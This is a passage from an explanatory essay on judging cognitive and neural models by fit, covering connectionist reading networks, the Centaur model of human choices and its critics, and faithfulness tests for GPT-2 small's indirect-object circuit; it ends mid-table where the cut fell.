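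The network's error scores for the same words showed the same pattern. To show why, Seidenberg and McClelland gave the trained network ten more training trials on a single word and measured how its error score for "tint" changed. Training on "mint" lowered the error, training on "pint" raised it, and training on "rasp" made almost no difference. Training on "tint" itself cut the error from 8.92 to 2.50. A word's own training therefore matters most, and common words get enough of it to overcome the influence of similarly spelled words, while rare exceptions do not.

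The network reproduced several other findings:

- Among rare words, people are slowest on those with unusual spellings, such as "aisle".
- Having many neighbours makes more difference to rare words than to common ones.
- Invented words based on exceptions, such as "mave", take longer than those based on regular words, such as "nust".

Seidenberg and McClelland also collected 14 comparisons of regular words and exceptions from eight experiments. Across these, how much harder exceptions were for the network correlated at 0.915 with how much longer people took to read them.

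Most of this did not count against the dual-route account, which also predicts that exceptions will be slow. Words like "gave" offered a better test. "Gave" obeys the rules, so on the dual-route account the existence of "have" should not slow it down. In 1979 Robert Glushko had found that such words were slowed, and his result became a leading argument against the two routes, though later experiments gave mixed results. On one set of words for which Glushko had found a 17-millisecond delay, the network showed almost none. Seidenberg and McClelland blamed his word list, which repeated endings with different pronunciations, as in "none", "cone" and "gone". An earlier experiment supported this explanation, having produced the effect only with such repetition. But this meant that their network and the dual-route account made nearly the same prediction for these words. Stronger evidence for a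 graded process came in 1990, when Debra Jared and colleagues argued that the delay depends on the balance between neighbours that share a word's pronunciation and those that do not.

### The network's trouble with invented words

Derek Besner and colleagues tested the network on invented words in 1990. It correctly pronounced 59% of one list and 51% of another, while skilled readers scored 94% and 89%. Dual-route theorists would expect this result from a network that had in effect built a word store and never learned the rules.

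In their reply, *More Words but Still No Lexicon* (Seidenberg and McClelland, 1990), the modellers agreed that people did better. They disputed some of the scoring and gave their own counts for three lists:

| Source of the list | Examples | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Taraban and McClelland | "mave", "bint" | 13 of 96 (13.5%) |
| Glushko | "tife", "brean" | 13 of 52 (25%) |
| McCann and Besner | "vawx", "faije" | 66 of 160 (41.3%) |

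Besner's team had marked the network wrong for pronouncing "kead" to rhyme with "head", although this was the more common pronunciation of "-ead" in its training words. Seidenberg and McClelland counted this and three similar answers on Glushko's list as correct, which gave an error rate of 25%. The rate is 27% if the four answers are left out and 33% if they count as errors. Seidenberg and McClelland also pointed out that McCann and Besner had accepted any reasonable pronunciation from people, while the network had to match a single answer. This complaint was fair, but both of them later agreed in a paper with David Plaut and Karalyn Patterson that the network's performance was inadequate even allowing for the scoring.

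Their main defence was that the theory was sound but the program had implemented it inadequately in two ways. First, its vocabulary was too small. An adult knows around 30,000 words, about ten times as many as the network was trained on. This matters little for a familiar word, whose pronunciation depends mostly on training on the word itself, but the pronunciation of an invented word depends entirely on its neighbours. The three lists fitted this explanation, since the network made the fewest errors on the list whose items had the most neighbours in the training set, and the most errors on the list whose items had the fewest.

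The second was the coding of sounds. The feature triples did not tie together the features of a single sound, so similar sounds were easy to confuse. In 8 of the network's 13 errors on Glushko's list, its answer differed from the correct one by a single feature, as when it pronounced "tife" as "tive". About two-thirds of its errors on McCann and Besner's list were also this close. Seidenberg and McClelland admitted that they had been wrong to say in 1989 that the coding made no important difference.

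Seidenberg and McClelland also suggested that people use special strategies. In one experiment, readers pronounced the "th" in strings such as "thuf" as in "thin" more than 80% of the time, while the network used this sound and the one in "thine" about equally often. They wrote that the readers may have noticed how many items began with "th" and settled on one sound for all of them. This is possible, but their evidence that readers can adopt such a strategy came from another experiment, in which the instructions told people to do so.

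### When it is fair to blame the implementation

Any working program contains details that its builders do not consider part of their theory, so a flaw in the program does not necessarily refute the theory. But Seidenberg and McClelland offered the network's successes as the main evidence for it. If the details always explain the network's failures, they may explain its successes too. Michael McCloskey argued in 1991 that it is very hard to tell which of a network's properties cause a failure, or to predict the effect of changing one.

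The defence was more than an excuse because it named particular parts of the program and explained why they would cause this kind of error. It also implied a prediction that could be tested by building another network, namely that one with better coding or a larger vocabulary should read invented words well and still read exception words well.

Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996) replaced the old coding in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*. They argued that it made the network learn the same letter sounds repeatedly. The letter l has the same sound in "log", "glad" and "split", but the three words have no letter triples in common, so the network had to learn the sound of l separately for each. The new code divided a word into the consonants before the vowel, the vowel, and the consonants after it. Each part had its own units for letters and for common combinations such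 as "th" and "ee". The code did not need to record the order of sounds within each part, because English usually allows only one order. If s, t and r all come before the vowel, the word must begin with "str". A few extra units handled pairs that can occur in either order, such as the p and s in "clasp" and "lapse".

The new network had 105 spelling units, 100 hidden units and 61 sound units. It had 17,061 adjustable weights, compared with about 250,000 in the old network. The modellers could read its pronunciation directly from the active sound units, without a list of candidates. They trained it on 2,998 words, only 101 more than the old network.

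After training, it pronounced every word in its vocabulary correctly, though it gave only one pronunciation for words like "lead" that have two. *Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers (Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg, 1995), had tested two similar networks on the same invented words. The table shows how often people and networks gave the pronunciation that follows standard spelling rules.

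| | Glushko's items based on regular words | Glushko's items based on exceptions | McCann and Besner's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled readers | 93.8% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| 1989 network | 60.5% | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| 1995 networks | 94.2% | 69.8% | 88.8% |
| 1996 network | 97.7% | 72.1% | 85.0% |

The scores in the middle column are low partly because any pronunciation that breaks the rules counts as an error, even if it matches real words. The rules give "grook" the vowel of "boot", but 11 of the 12 words ending in "-ook" in the training set have the vowel of "took", and the 1996 network gave "grook" that vowel too. If any pronunciation that the ending has in a real word counts as correct, the network made no errors on these items and people made errors on about 4% of them.

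Plaut and colleagues were less even-handed with McCann and Besner's list. They left out four items the network had got wrong and counted its answer to a fifth item as correct, which raised its score from 85.0% to 90.8%, just above the readers' 88.6%. They had reasons for each change. For example, no training word had a j after the vowel, so the network could not have learned to pronounce "jinje". But the readers' score still included "jinje". Plaut and colleagues acknowledged that the network's failures were real shortcomings.

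The results refuted the claim that no single network can read both exceptions and invented words, unless the network had developed two separate routes internally. Plaut and colleagues found no sign of such a division among its hidden units. The results also supported half of the 1990 defence. The vocabulary had hardly grown, so its size could not have limited the old network's performance. Max Coltheart and colleagues had already provided evidence for this in 1993 with a program that learned spelling rules from the old network's vocabulary and read invented words much better than the network did. Plaut and colleagues correctly objected that the program's designers had built in a great deal of knowledge about how letters relate to sounds, but the program's success still suggests that the vocabulary held enough information for a learner that started with the right assumptions.

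The new network also started with more of these assumptions. In 1989, Seidenberg and McClelland had wanted to build in as little of the solution as possible. The 1996 code included units for "th" and "ph" and a fixed order for consonants. Plaut and colleagues argued that children know the sound patterns of their language before they learn to read, but they called it "certainly suspect" to give the network a complete spelling code from the start. They also changed the training error measure, adjusted the learning rate separately for each connection, and added a slight pull of all weights towards zero, which tends to help a network with new items. They did not consider this last change critical. Still, comparing the old and new networks does not show how much of the improvement came from the coding alone.

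The repair also weakened part of the earlier fit to human reading times. People are hardly slower on common exceptions than on common regular words, and the 1989 network had matched this. The 1996 network could read invented words, but its error scores were higher for common exceptions than for common regular words. Plaut and colleagues then built a version that settled gradually on its answer, so its settling time could be compared directly with reading time, without an error score.

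### Predicting the time for each word

The correlation of 0.915 in the 1989 paper was calculated from 14 points. Each point was the difference between two averages, such as those for 24 exceptions and 24 regular words. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual words. But the network gives each word its own error score, so researchers could also test whether these scores predict which words take people longest to read aloud.

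Besner's team had complained in 1990 that it predicted this poorly. Seidenberg and McClelland answered with reading times that Seidenberg and Gloria Waters had collected from 30 people for about 3,000 words. A squared correlation gives the share of the variance (here, the differences in reading time between words) that a set of predictors accounts for.

| Predictors | Correlation with reading time | Share of variance |
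|---|---|---|
| Error score | 0.29 | about 8% |
| Error score and number of letters | 0.41 | about 17% |
| Error score, number of letters and first sound | about 0.7 | about half |

The first sound makes such a difference partly because a microphone detects some sounds later than others. Seidenberg and McClelland noted that word frequency added almost nothing once the error score and length were in the equation, and they counted this in the network's favour. But they had entered the error score first, so the analysis attributed to it everything it shared with frequency. The two were bound to overlap considerably because they had used each word's log frequency to decide how often to train the network on it. These figures do not show how well frequency would have done by itself.

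Spieler and Balota (1997), in *Bringing Computational Models of Word Naming Down to the Item Level*, made that comparison. They had 30 people read 2,820 words and used the 1989 and 1996 networks to try to predict the average time for each word. At best, the networks accounted for slightly more of the variance than log frequency, but they accounted for much less than log frequency, word length and number of neighbours combined.

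Word frequency is a useful baseline because it shows how much of the fit to reading times requires a network. It cannot pronounce words, and nobody would prefer it to a network as an account of how people read. But the modellers had already given the network log frequency through the training schedule, so if the network predicts reading times only slightly better than log frequency does, the fit gives little reason to believe in its hidden units or its way of learning. Pinker and Prince's count of vowel changes was the same kind of baseline for the past-tense model.

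The modellers' reply, *Evaluating Word-Reading Models at the Item Level* (Seidenberg and Plaut, 1998), gave two reasons why the networks could not be expected to explain much of the variance. The networks did not model letter recognition or speech production, which affect how long each word takes to read aloud but have little to do with the theory. Part of the variance was also random error, which no model should reproduce. Seidenberg and Plaut argued that a theory should be tested at the level of detail at which it makes its claims.

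Their first point explains part of the result. Longer words take longer to read aloud partly because they have more letters to recognise, and the networks received all the letters at once, so a combination of predictors that included word length would be expected to beat them. But random error limits how well log frequency can predict reading times as much as it limits the networks, so it cannot explain why the networks were barely ahead of log frequency.

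In *The Utility of Item-Level Analyses in Model Evaluation*, Balota and Spieler (1998) responded that the networks should have had an advantage, because they included several influences on reading that the simple predictors left out. They also reported that the average times for individual words were fairly consistent across four large studies, which would not happen if the times were mostly noise. Frequency, length and number of neighbours predicted reading times better than the networks did, even on the small sets of words that psychologists normally use in experiments. This counts against the argument about levels of detail, because such experiments had supplied the original evidence for the networks.

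By 2013, predicting how long people take to read individual words had become a major challenge for models of reading, according to *The unbearable articulatory nature of naming* (Rey, Courrieu and colleagues, 2013). Researchers were still uncertain how much of the variance in these times was noise, because most large studies had each person read each word once. If one person takes 400 milliseconds to read "bread" and another takes 600, the difference might be chance, or the second person might be slower in general or more affected by some property of the word. *The unexplained nature of reading* (Adelman, Marquis and colleagues, 2013) separated chance from individual differences by having four people read the same 2,820 words 50 times each, over 100 sessions.

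Adelman and colleagues then tried to predict each person's times with an equation based on 31 properties of the words. It did better than the cognitive models of the day, including descendants of the dual-route account. After they set aside noise and the effect of the first sound, about two-thirds of the remaining variance between words was still unexplained. The four participants had read every word dozens of times and may not be typical readers, but for them, noise and the delay in detecting speech cannot account for most of what the models missed.

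## What a good fit proves

Word frequency predicted reading times almost as well as the reading networks did, which raises the question of how much a match between a model's output and people's behaviour should increase our confidence in the model. Psychologists argued about this throughout the PDP period, and the argument resumed in 2025 over a language model trained on more than ten million human choices.

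### Models that can fit anything

In 1988 the psychologist Dominic Massaro showed that networks with hidden units could fit data generated by incompatible processes. A good fit by such a network therefore does not show which of those processes produced the data.

Massaro studied speech perception, in which listeners combine what they hear with what they see of the speaker's lips. In a hypothetical experiment that illustrates the difficulty, people watch a video of someone speaking and report "ba" or "da". In some trials, the sound doesn't match the lip movements.

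| Sound | Lips | "Da" responses |
|---|---|---|
| ba | ba | 10% |
| da | ba | 40% |
| ba | da | 40% |
| da | da | ? |

Suppose one theory says that listeners average the support from the two sources. Changing the sound from "ba" to "da" then adds 30 points whatever the lip movements, so the missing figure should be 70%. Another theory says that listeners multiply odds. The odds of a "da" response are 1 to 9 in the first row and 2 to 3 in the second, so changing the sound multiplies them by 6. Multiplying the odds in the third row by 6 gives 4 to 1, or 80%.

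Suppose a network has one input unit for a "da" sound, another for "da" lips, and a hidden unit that comes on only when both are on. The weight from the hidden unit to the output affects only the last row. One value of this weight gives 70%, another gives 80%, and a large negative value gives 5%. Training will find whichever value fits the data. If the experiment produces 80%, the multiplying theory has passed a test it could have failed, and the result counts against the averaging theory. The network also fits this result, but it would have fitted 5% just as well.

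Networks without this freedom can fail. In *Connectionist Models of Speech Perception*, Massaro argued from experiments that listeners keep information from two sources separate, even though both influence the answer. He took this as strong evidence against networks in which units at different levels pass activation back and forth, because the sources would then affect each other. He also reported evidence against the additive way feed-forward networks combine inputs.

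Massaro's objection is strongest when the modeller trains the network on the human responses themselves. The 1989 reading network was trained on pronunciations, not reading times, so its hidden units alone could not guarantee that it would do worse on the words people found hard. But its builders were still free to choose the coding, the vocabulary, the training schedule and the measure to compare with people, and Pinker and Prince had already shown how much a schedule can contribute to a result.

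### What a fit leaves out

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that psychologists were wrong to believe a theory with adjustable parameters because it closely fitted their data. Before a reader can decide how much a fit should count, they said, the reader needs to know three further things:

- What the theory rules out. In the speech example, the averaging theory rules out every answer except 70%, while the network rules out nothing.
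- How variable the data are. If the experiment gives 79%, plus or minus 2 points, the averaging theory is wrong. If it gives 79%, plus or minus 10 points, both theories survive.
- How likely other results were. Almost anyone would expect more "da" responses when both sources say "da" than when only one does. A theory that predicts only "more than 40%" therefore gains little by being right, even though it rules out a good deal.

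Roberts and Pashler added that they could find no theory in the history of psychology that had been supported mainly by good fits and had led to demonstrable progress. The claim depends heavily on how "mainly" is interpreted, but the reading networks are consistent with it. The 1989 network's failure on invented words, rather than its many successes, led its builders to a better design, because it showed them that the coding of sounds and letters mattered.

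Their remedy is to work out which results the theory allows, measure precisely enough to tell whether the actual result is among them, and check that other plausible results would have contradicted the theory. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, turned this into a comparison between two distributions. One gives the results the theory predicts before anyone collects data, and the other gives the results researchers would find plausible. If the first covers everything in the second, no plausible result could have counted against the theory.

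### Is a network a theory?

One can't say what a theory rules out without knowing what the theory is. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, denied that a connectionist network is a theory of a human ability, or even a simulation of such a theory. A modeller can build a network that reads aloud without being able to explain how it does so. McCloskey saw a working network as a starting point for research, like an animal model. A biologist may study rats because some experiments on people would be impractical or unethical, but a rat is not a theory of people. The biologist still has to explain what happens in the rat, then find out whether the same explanation holds for people.

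Green (2001) objected in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* that nobody has grounds for generalising from a network to people like those biologists have for generalising from rats. Rats and people share much of their physiology and evolutionary history. Green also argued that running a network is not an experiment, because its output follows from its equations. This second objection seems weaker. The output of a weather model also follows from its equations, but meteorologists still have to run the model to learn what the equations imply, and they test it by comparing the forecast with the weather.

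Interpretability researchers avoid Green's first objection as long as they explain one particular network. The objection applies again when they analyze a small network for convenience and assume that a much larger one works the same way.

Seidenberg answered McCloskey in 1993 by distinguishing descriptive from explanatory theories. According to Goldsmith, Seidenberg argued that a descriptive theory starts from experimental results, organises them and predicts new ones. An explanatory theory uses a few concepts that researchers have reasons to accept independently of the task. Seidenberg thought that connectionism supplied such concepts, and that combining them with facts about English spelling and sound would produce a theory of reading. On this view, the theory consisted of principles, and the modeller used the network to find out what followed from them. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist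 Models and Psychological Evidence*, had already defended modelling as a way to work out what general principles imply for experiments.

Seidenberg's example was the 1989 reading network. He pointed to its broad claim that one process is enough, and to the new link it made between the effects of frequency and consistent spelling, which both come from the same weights. This is a real gain because the principle was not invented to explain that one result.

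However, the principles produce predictions only when combined with the added facts, and the modellers could revise those facts. When the 1989 network misread invented words, they kept the principles and changed the coding. That was reasonable, but it shows that the principles alone had not ruled out much. Goldsmith notes that some of the claims associated with the network preceded the modelling and others emerged from it. A claim that emerges while the modeller is matching known results needs to be tested in a new experiment before a match can count as a successful prediction.

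In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Green reopened the dispute in the online journal *Psycoloquy*. In traditional computer models of thought, a variable or a rule stands for something in the theory, such as a belief or a step of reasoning. Green asked what the units and connections of a PDP network stand for. Modellers denied that individual units were concepts, but were also reluctant to call them neurons. If units and connections are the terms of a theory, the theory has hundreds or thousands of terms, many of them optional, and none corresponds to anything in particular.

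Green later illustrated the point with a historian who codes the political and economic conditions before many past uprisings and trains a network to output the outcome of each. The network is right in case after case, including the overthrow of the government in 1789, but its hidden units correspond to nothing in history or politics, and the historian still has no theory of revolutions. Green saw no reason to treat a network that gives human-like answers differently. He concluded that PDP modellers should either build in only what is known about neurons or say what else their units represent.

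Several commentators disagreed. Jonathan Grainger and Arthur Jacobs recommended localist networks, in which each unit stands for one identifiable thing, such as a word. According to Green, Jonathan Opie argued that all sciences idealise, as physicists do with frictionless planes, and that a model can include convenient fictions while other parts of it describe something real. Green accepted this but replied that the modeller then has to say which parts are fictions and which describe something real. Goldsmith thought that Green was looking for the theory in the wrong place, and that the useful terms, such as "stable attractor", describe how whole networks behave. A stable attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into from many nearby starting points.

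Goldsmith's best example was a study by David Plaut and Tim Shallice, who took an earlier network model of a reading disorder and varied its task, its wiring, its training procedure and the way they scored it. The pattern of errors hardly changed. All the versions had learned stable attractors for word meanings. The study answers much of Green's complaint, because Plaut and Shallice could say which property produced the result and which details were optional. It also supports McCloskey, because they had to experiment on the network to find this out.

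### The architecture nobody chose

Max Coltheart, the leading dual-route theorist, agreed that simulation exposes the gaps in a verbal theory, because a program will not run until someone fills them. It can also refute a claim that something is impossible. Coltheart had claimed that no single procedure could read both "pint" and an invented word like "zint". He conceded that if a network did so, the dispute would become one about which procedure people use.

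Coltheart's doubts were about trained networks. In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, he distinguished a network's wiring from its functional architecture, the resulting division of labour. The modeller chooses the number of units and how they connect, but training determines whether some hidden units specialise in exceptions while others handle regular spellings. Psychologists who ask whether people read by one route or two are asking about functional architecture, which nobody designs in a trained network.

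Coltheart then argued that there is no particular reason to expect training to find the human solution. A network can perform a task such as reading aloud with many different settings of its weights, and people presumably use only one of these solutions. Modellers start from random weights, so chance may determine which solution the network reaches. They also usually keep the starting weights small, which may favour solutions with small weights.

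The number of hidden units is another arbitrary choice that may affect the results. An early version of the improved reading network had 100 hidden units and learned about 3,000 words, some 700 of them exceptions. Its builders looked for hidden units reserved for exceptions and found none. Coltheart pointed out that the network had seven exceptions for every hidden unit, so it could not give each exception its own. With 700 or more hidden units, it might have handled exceptions differently.

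Coltheart proposed a test of whether training favours some solutions over others. A researcher would build a network with more than 100 hidden units to read 100 exception words and some regular words. They would set the weights by hand so that each exception word has its own hidden unit and the other units handle the general patterns, then check that the network can also read invented words. Next, they would erase the weights and train the network many times from random starts to see whether it ever finds the hand-set solution. In Coltheart's experience, which he called extremely limited, networks spread the work over many units even when a solution with one unit per item was available.

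Coltheart preferred to decide on the functional architecture first and wire it in by hand, so that the theorist knows exactly what theory the model implements. But such a model cannot explain how people acquire the ability, and explaining that was much of PDP's appeal. His argument also assumes that everyone reads in basically the same way. He knew of no evidence that they don't, but if people did differ, several of the solutions found by training could each be correct for different readers.

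Most of these objections do not affect interpretability researchers, because they do not need a network's solution to match the human one. But Coltheart's first objection, that the functional architecture of a large network may be very hard to discover, does affect them, because discovering it is their whole aim. This is even harder when several different circuits reproduce the same output, as in some modern networks.

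A modeller can also credit the wrong part of a network with its success. Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, discussed the same early version of the reading network. Its builders had introduced the new coding at the same time as feedback connections that let activity settle into attractors, and they suggested that the attractors let it read invented words. Andrews thought the coding alone might explain the improvement, because it divided words into the same parts that rule-based theories use. The 1996 network supports this suspicion, since its first version used the new coding without feedback and read invented words about as well.

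### Standards and early enthusiasm

In a 1994 survey of models of word recognition, Grainger and Jacobs wanted modellers to judge a model by its simplicity, its openness to refutation and its generality as well as its fit. Generality meant that a model should also work for kinds of words, tasks and measurements other than those its builders had in mind. This makes flexibility harder to exploit, because a modeller who adjusts a network to match average naming times has to use the same network to predict errors, or to decide whether a string of letters is a word. But generality can conflict with simplicity, since a network that covers more tasks usually needs more parameters, and the list includes no rule for how much of one to give up for the other.

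In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that neglecting such questions had twice harmed connectionism. In the 1960s Frank Rosenblatt proved that his learning rule would solve any classification problem that his perceptron could solve at all. Researchers rushed to demonstrate what the perceptron could do, until Minsky and Papert proved that many problems were beyond it. After 1986 backpropagation removed that limit, and by 1989 mathematicians had shown that a network with enough hidden units could approximate practically any function. Researchers again produced demonstrations, this time across psychology, but in Jones and Love's view they spent too little effort on what it would mean for the brain to work like this, or on which versions of the idea the evidence supported. When critics attacked, little remained of the theory except a vague claim that the brain learns from feedback to predict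 its environment.

Jones and Love used this history to warn psychologists who model thought as probabilistic inference, so they had a reason to state its lesson strongly. They acknowledged that the period made important theoretical contributions, and that attacks such as Pinker and Prince's helped in the long run by directing attention to the hard problems. Their account agrees well with Massaro's objection. The proof that networks can approximate almost any function was good news for engineers, but it also meant that a good fit was weaker evidence about people unless the network was further restricted.

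### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) took behavioural fit further than any PDP modeller could. Its dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, with each experiment rewritten as text. A participant's choices between two slot machines, for example, became a series of sentences giving each choice and the points it won.

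They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices, and named the result Centaur. They left the model's original weights unchanged and trained only small added components, equal to 0.15% of its size. Training corrected the model only on the words that recorded a person's choice, so it did not learn to predict the instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

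To score it, they used the probability that Centaur gave to each choice a person actually made:

score for one choice = −ln(probability given to that choice)

The researchers trained the model on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest, then on experiments that were not in the training data. They compared it with the original Llama and the best existing psychological model for each task. Lower scores are better, with 0 for certainty in the right answer and 0.69 for guessing between two options.

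| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, average | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines, three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, Centaur's 0.44 means that it gave a typical choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychological models. Centaur beat those models in every experiment but one. It also helped to predict how long people took to respond, on the assumption that they are slower when the options are more evenly balanced. That assumption came from an older psychological law and linked the model's output to response times, as the error score had for the 1989 reading network.

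How impressive these margins are depends partly on the rival models. In the three-option test, guessing would have scored 1.10, so the psychological model did barely better than chance. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that psychologists normally fit such models to each participant separately and test them on that person's remaining choices. Testing the models on new people puts them at a disadvantage.

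Testing on new people shows that Centaur had not simply memorised its training data. But Massaro's question remains, because Centaur learned directly from human responses. If the same system would have learned the choices of a very different creature equally well, its success in predicting human choices is weak evidence that it works the way people do.

### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Before each prediction, Centaur receives everything the participant has done so far. This history can help a lot in predicting the next choice, whatever the task. If someone repeats their last choice 90% of the time, a model that always gives a repeat a 90% probability will score about 0.33, without any information about slot machines or points. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from such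 patterns. When they removed the task, Centaur still beat psychological models, but when they removed the history of choices, it did worse than those models in some tasks.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In separate conditions, they removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, or removed all the text except the choices. Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two tasks when given only the choices. It scored best with the original text, so it was using some of the task information.

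Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The false instruction is their weakest evidence. The participants never received it, and the text still showed them choosing other letters, so a good predictor of their choices should ignore it. The condition with only the choices is stronger evidence. It shows that a model can beat the best theory of a task without any information about the task, so the score on those tests does not measure knowledge of how people do it.

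A stricter test is to let the model make a whole series of choices, feeding its own previous answers back in. Binz and colleagues did this on three tasks and called it a much stronger test than prediction. In one of them, the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and know how many choices they have left. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78. It also chose the less familiar machine about as often as people did.

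Namazova and colleagues got a less favourable result on the same task. People choose the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, and then shift towards the better machine. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as a standard learning model did, but showed neither pattern when it made the choices itself. The two teams' results for points are compatible, since Centaur could match people's average while making different choices, but their results for exploration are harder to reconcile.

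Namazova and colleagues also tried a task in which one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the rates swapping after 50 trials. In some runs Centaur never switched to the better machine. Unmodified Llama predicted less well than Centaur but switched more convincingly. The comparison data came from a simple learning model, not from people, so the result is better evidence that a model can predict choices well but generate them poorly than it is of how far Centaur is from human behaviour. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people did.

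Other critics asked what behaviour Centaur rules out. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) observes that no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes, but argues that Centaur could learn either pattern from suitable data. The paper also compares Centaur's 70 billion parameters with its 10 million training choices. Only the added components were trainable, but they have about 105 million parameters, or about ten for every choice.

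An earlier test by Binz and colleagues doesn't settle this. In a game where players predict an opponent's moves, Centaur was right 64% of the time about human opponents and 35% of the time about an artificial one, much as people are. But the test only shows what Centaur does after training on human data. Finding out what it could have learned would require training a copy on invented, inhuman data and checking whether it fits those data less well.

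In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the related complaint that nobody had built the basic limits of human thought into the model. According to Whalen, in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*, Binz had said on publication that outside researchers needed to validate Centaur, and his team had released it for that purpose. Bowers's group tested its short-term memory and reaction times and found both very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol. Critics told O'Grady (2025), writing for *Science*, that it could recall far too many digits and respond faster than any human. These are the kinds of result Roberts and Pashler asked for, because almost any theory of human memory would rule them out.

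Orr and colleagues report that an early version of the Centaur paper presented the model as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version is more cautious. The published version describes such a model as a step towards a theory, and illustrates this with an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this strategy into a formal model and measured its fit with a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The strategy scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so people's choices contained a pattern that the strategy did not capture.

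They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert preferred it. A new model, which weighed the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability together instead of using one only to break ties, scored 71.7. It fits as well as Centaur, and unlike Centaur it is a definite claim about how people choose. Testing it on new participants would be a stronger test, because they used the same experiment to develop the model and to score it.

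Binz and colleagues also want to use interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for hypotheses inside Centaur. Researchers would then have to show that an explanation is true of Centaur before asking whether it is true of people. McCloskey thought researchers should treat any network this way.

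## Circuits that reproduce a network's output

PDP modellers supported a model of people by showing that it gave the same answers people did, and interpretability researchers often support an explanation of a network in the same way. The explanation is usually a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts. Researchers switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the network still behaves as before. But a match supports the circuit only if other circuits would not have matched equally well.

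### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

GPT-2 small gives every possible next word a score called a logit, and words with higher logits are more probable. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

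The network has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from earlier words in the text to later ones. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced what one head sent to the output with what the same head sent for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and looked for a large change in the logit difference. Then they looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups. The three main groups carry out a simple procedure:

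1. Duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that this name has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") take this information to the end of the sentence and steer the next group away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two more groups help detect the repeated name. Another group makes the right answer less likely, which Wang and colleagues speculate may keep the network from being overconfident. The last group consists of eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing.

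Wang and colleagues also checked some of these roles directly. For example, the name that a name mover attended to was among the five words it promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But they left all the network's MLP blocks running. These blocks process the information at each word position separately, and the network cannot do the task if all of them after the first layer are removed. The 26 heads therefore account for how names move through the network, but not for the whole computation.

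### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences containing three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name should come next, but not which name. They then judged the circuit by three criteria. In the formulas, M is the full network, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference.

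Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the network:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the network's 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a network has two identical routes to the answer and needs only one. A circuit containing one route matches the network perfectly. To catch this, the completeness criterion requires the circuit and the network to stay alike when the same set of heads, K, is removed from both:

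incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example, removing the circuit's only route leaves the circuit with nothing, while the network carries on using the other.

Minimality guards against the opposite mistake of including heads that do nothing. For each head v in the circuit, there must be some set K for which removing v as well makes a real difference:

minimality score = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

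Every head passed, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the network's original score. The circuit did less well on completeness. The gaps were small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched head by head for the set that would make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They could not say what most of these sets had in common.

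They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Random removals showed that the simpler circuit was much less complete, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have meant picking the worse explanation. However, the head-by-head search found similarly large completeness gaps in both circuits.

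### How the method changes the score

Researchers often report faithfulness as the percentage of the network's logit difference that the circuit recovers. The made-up numbers below illustrate how much this percentage can depend on details of the measurement. The last two columns show results for the same circuit under two ways of switching off the rest of the network.

| Sentence | Full network | Circuit, rest set to an average | Circuit, rest copied from another sentence |
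|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
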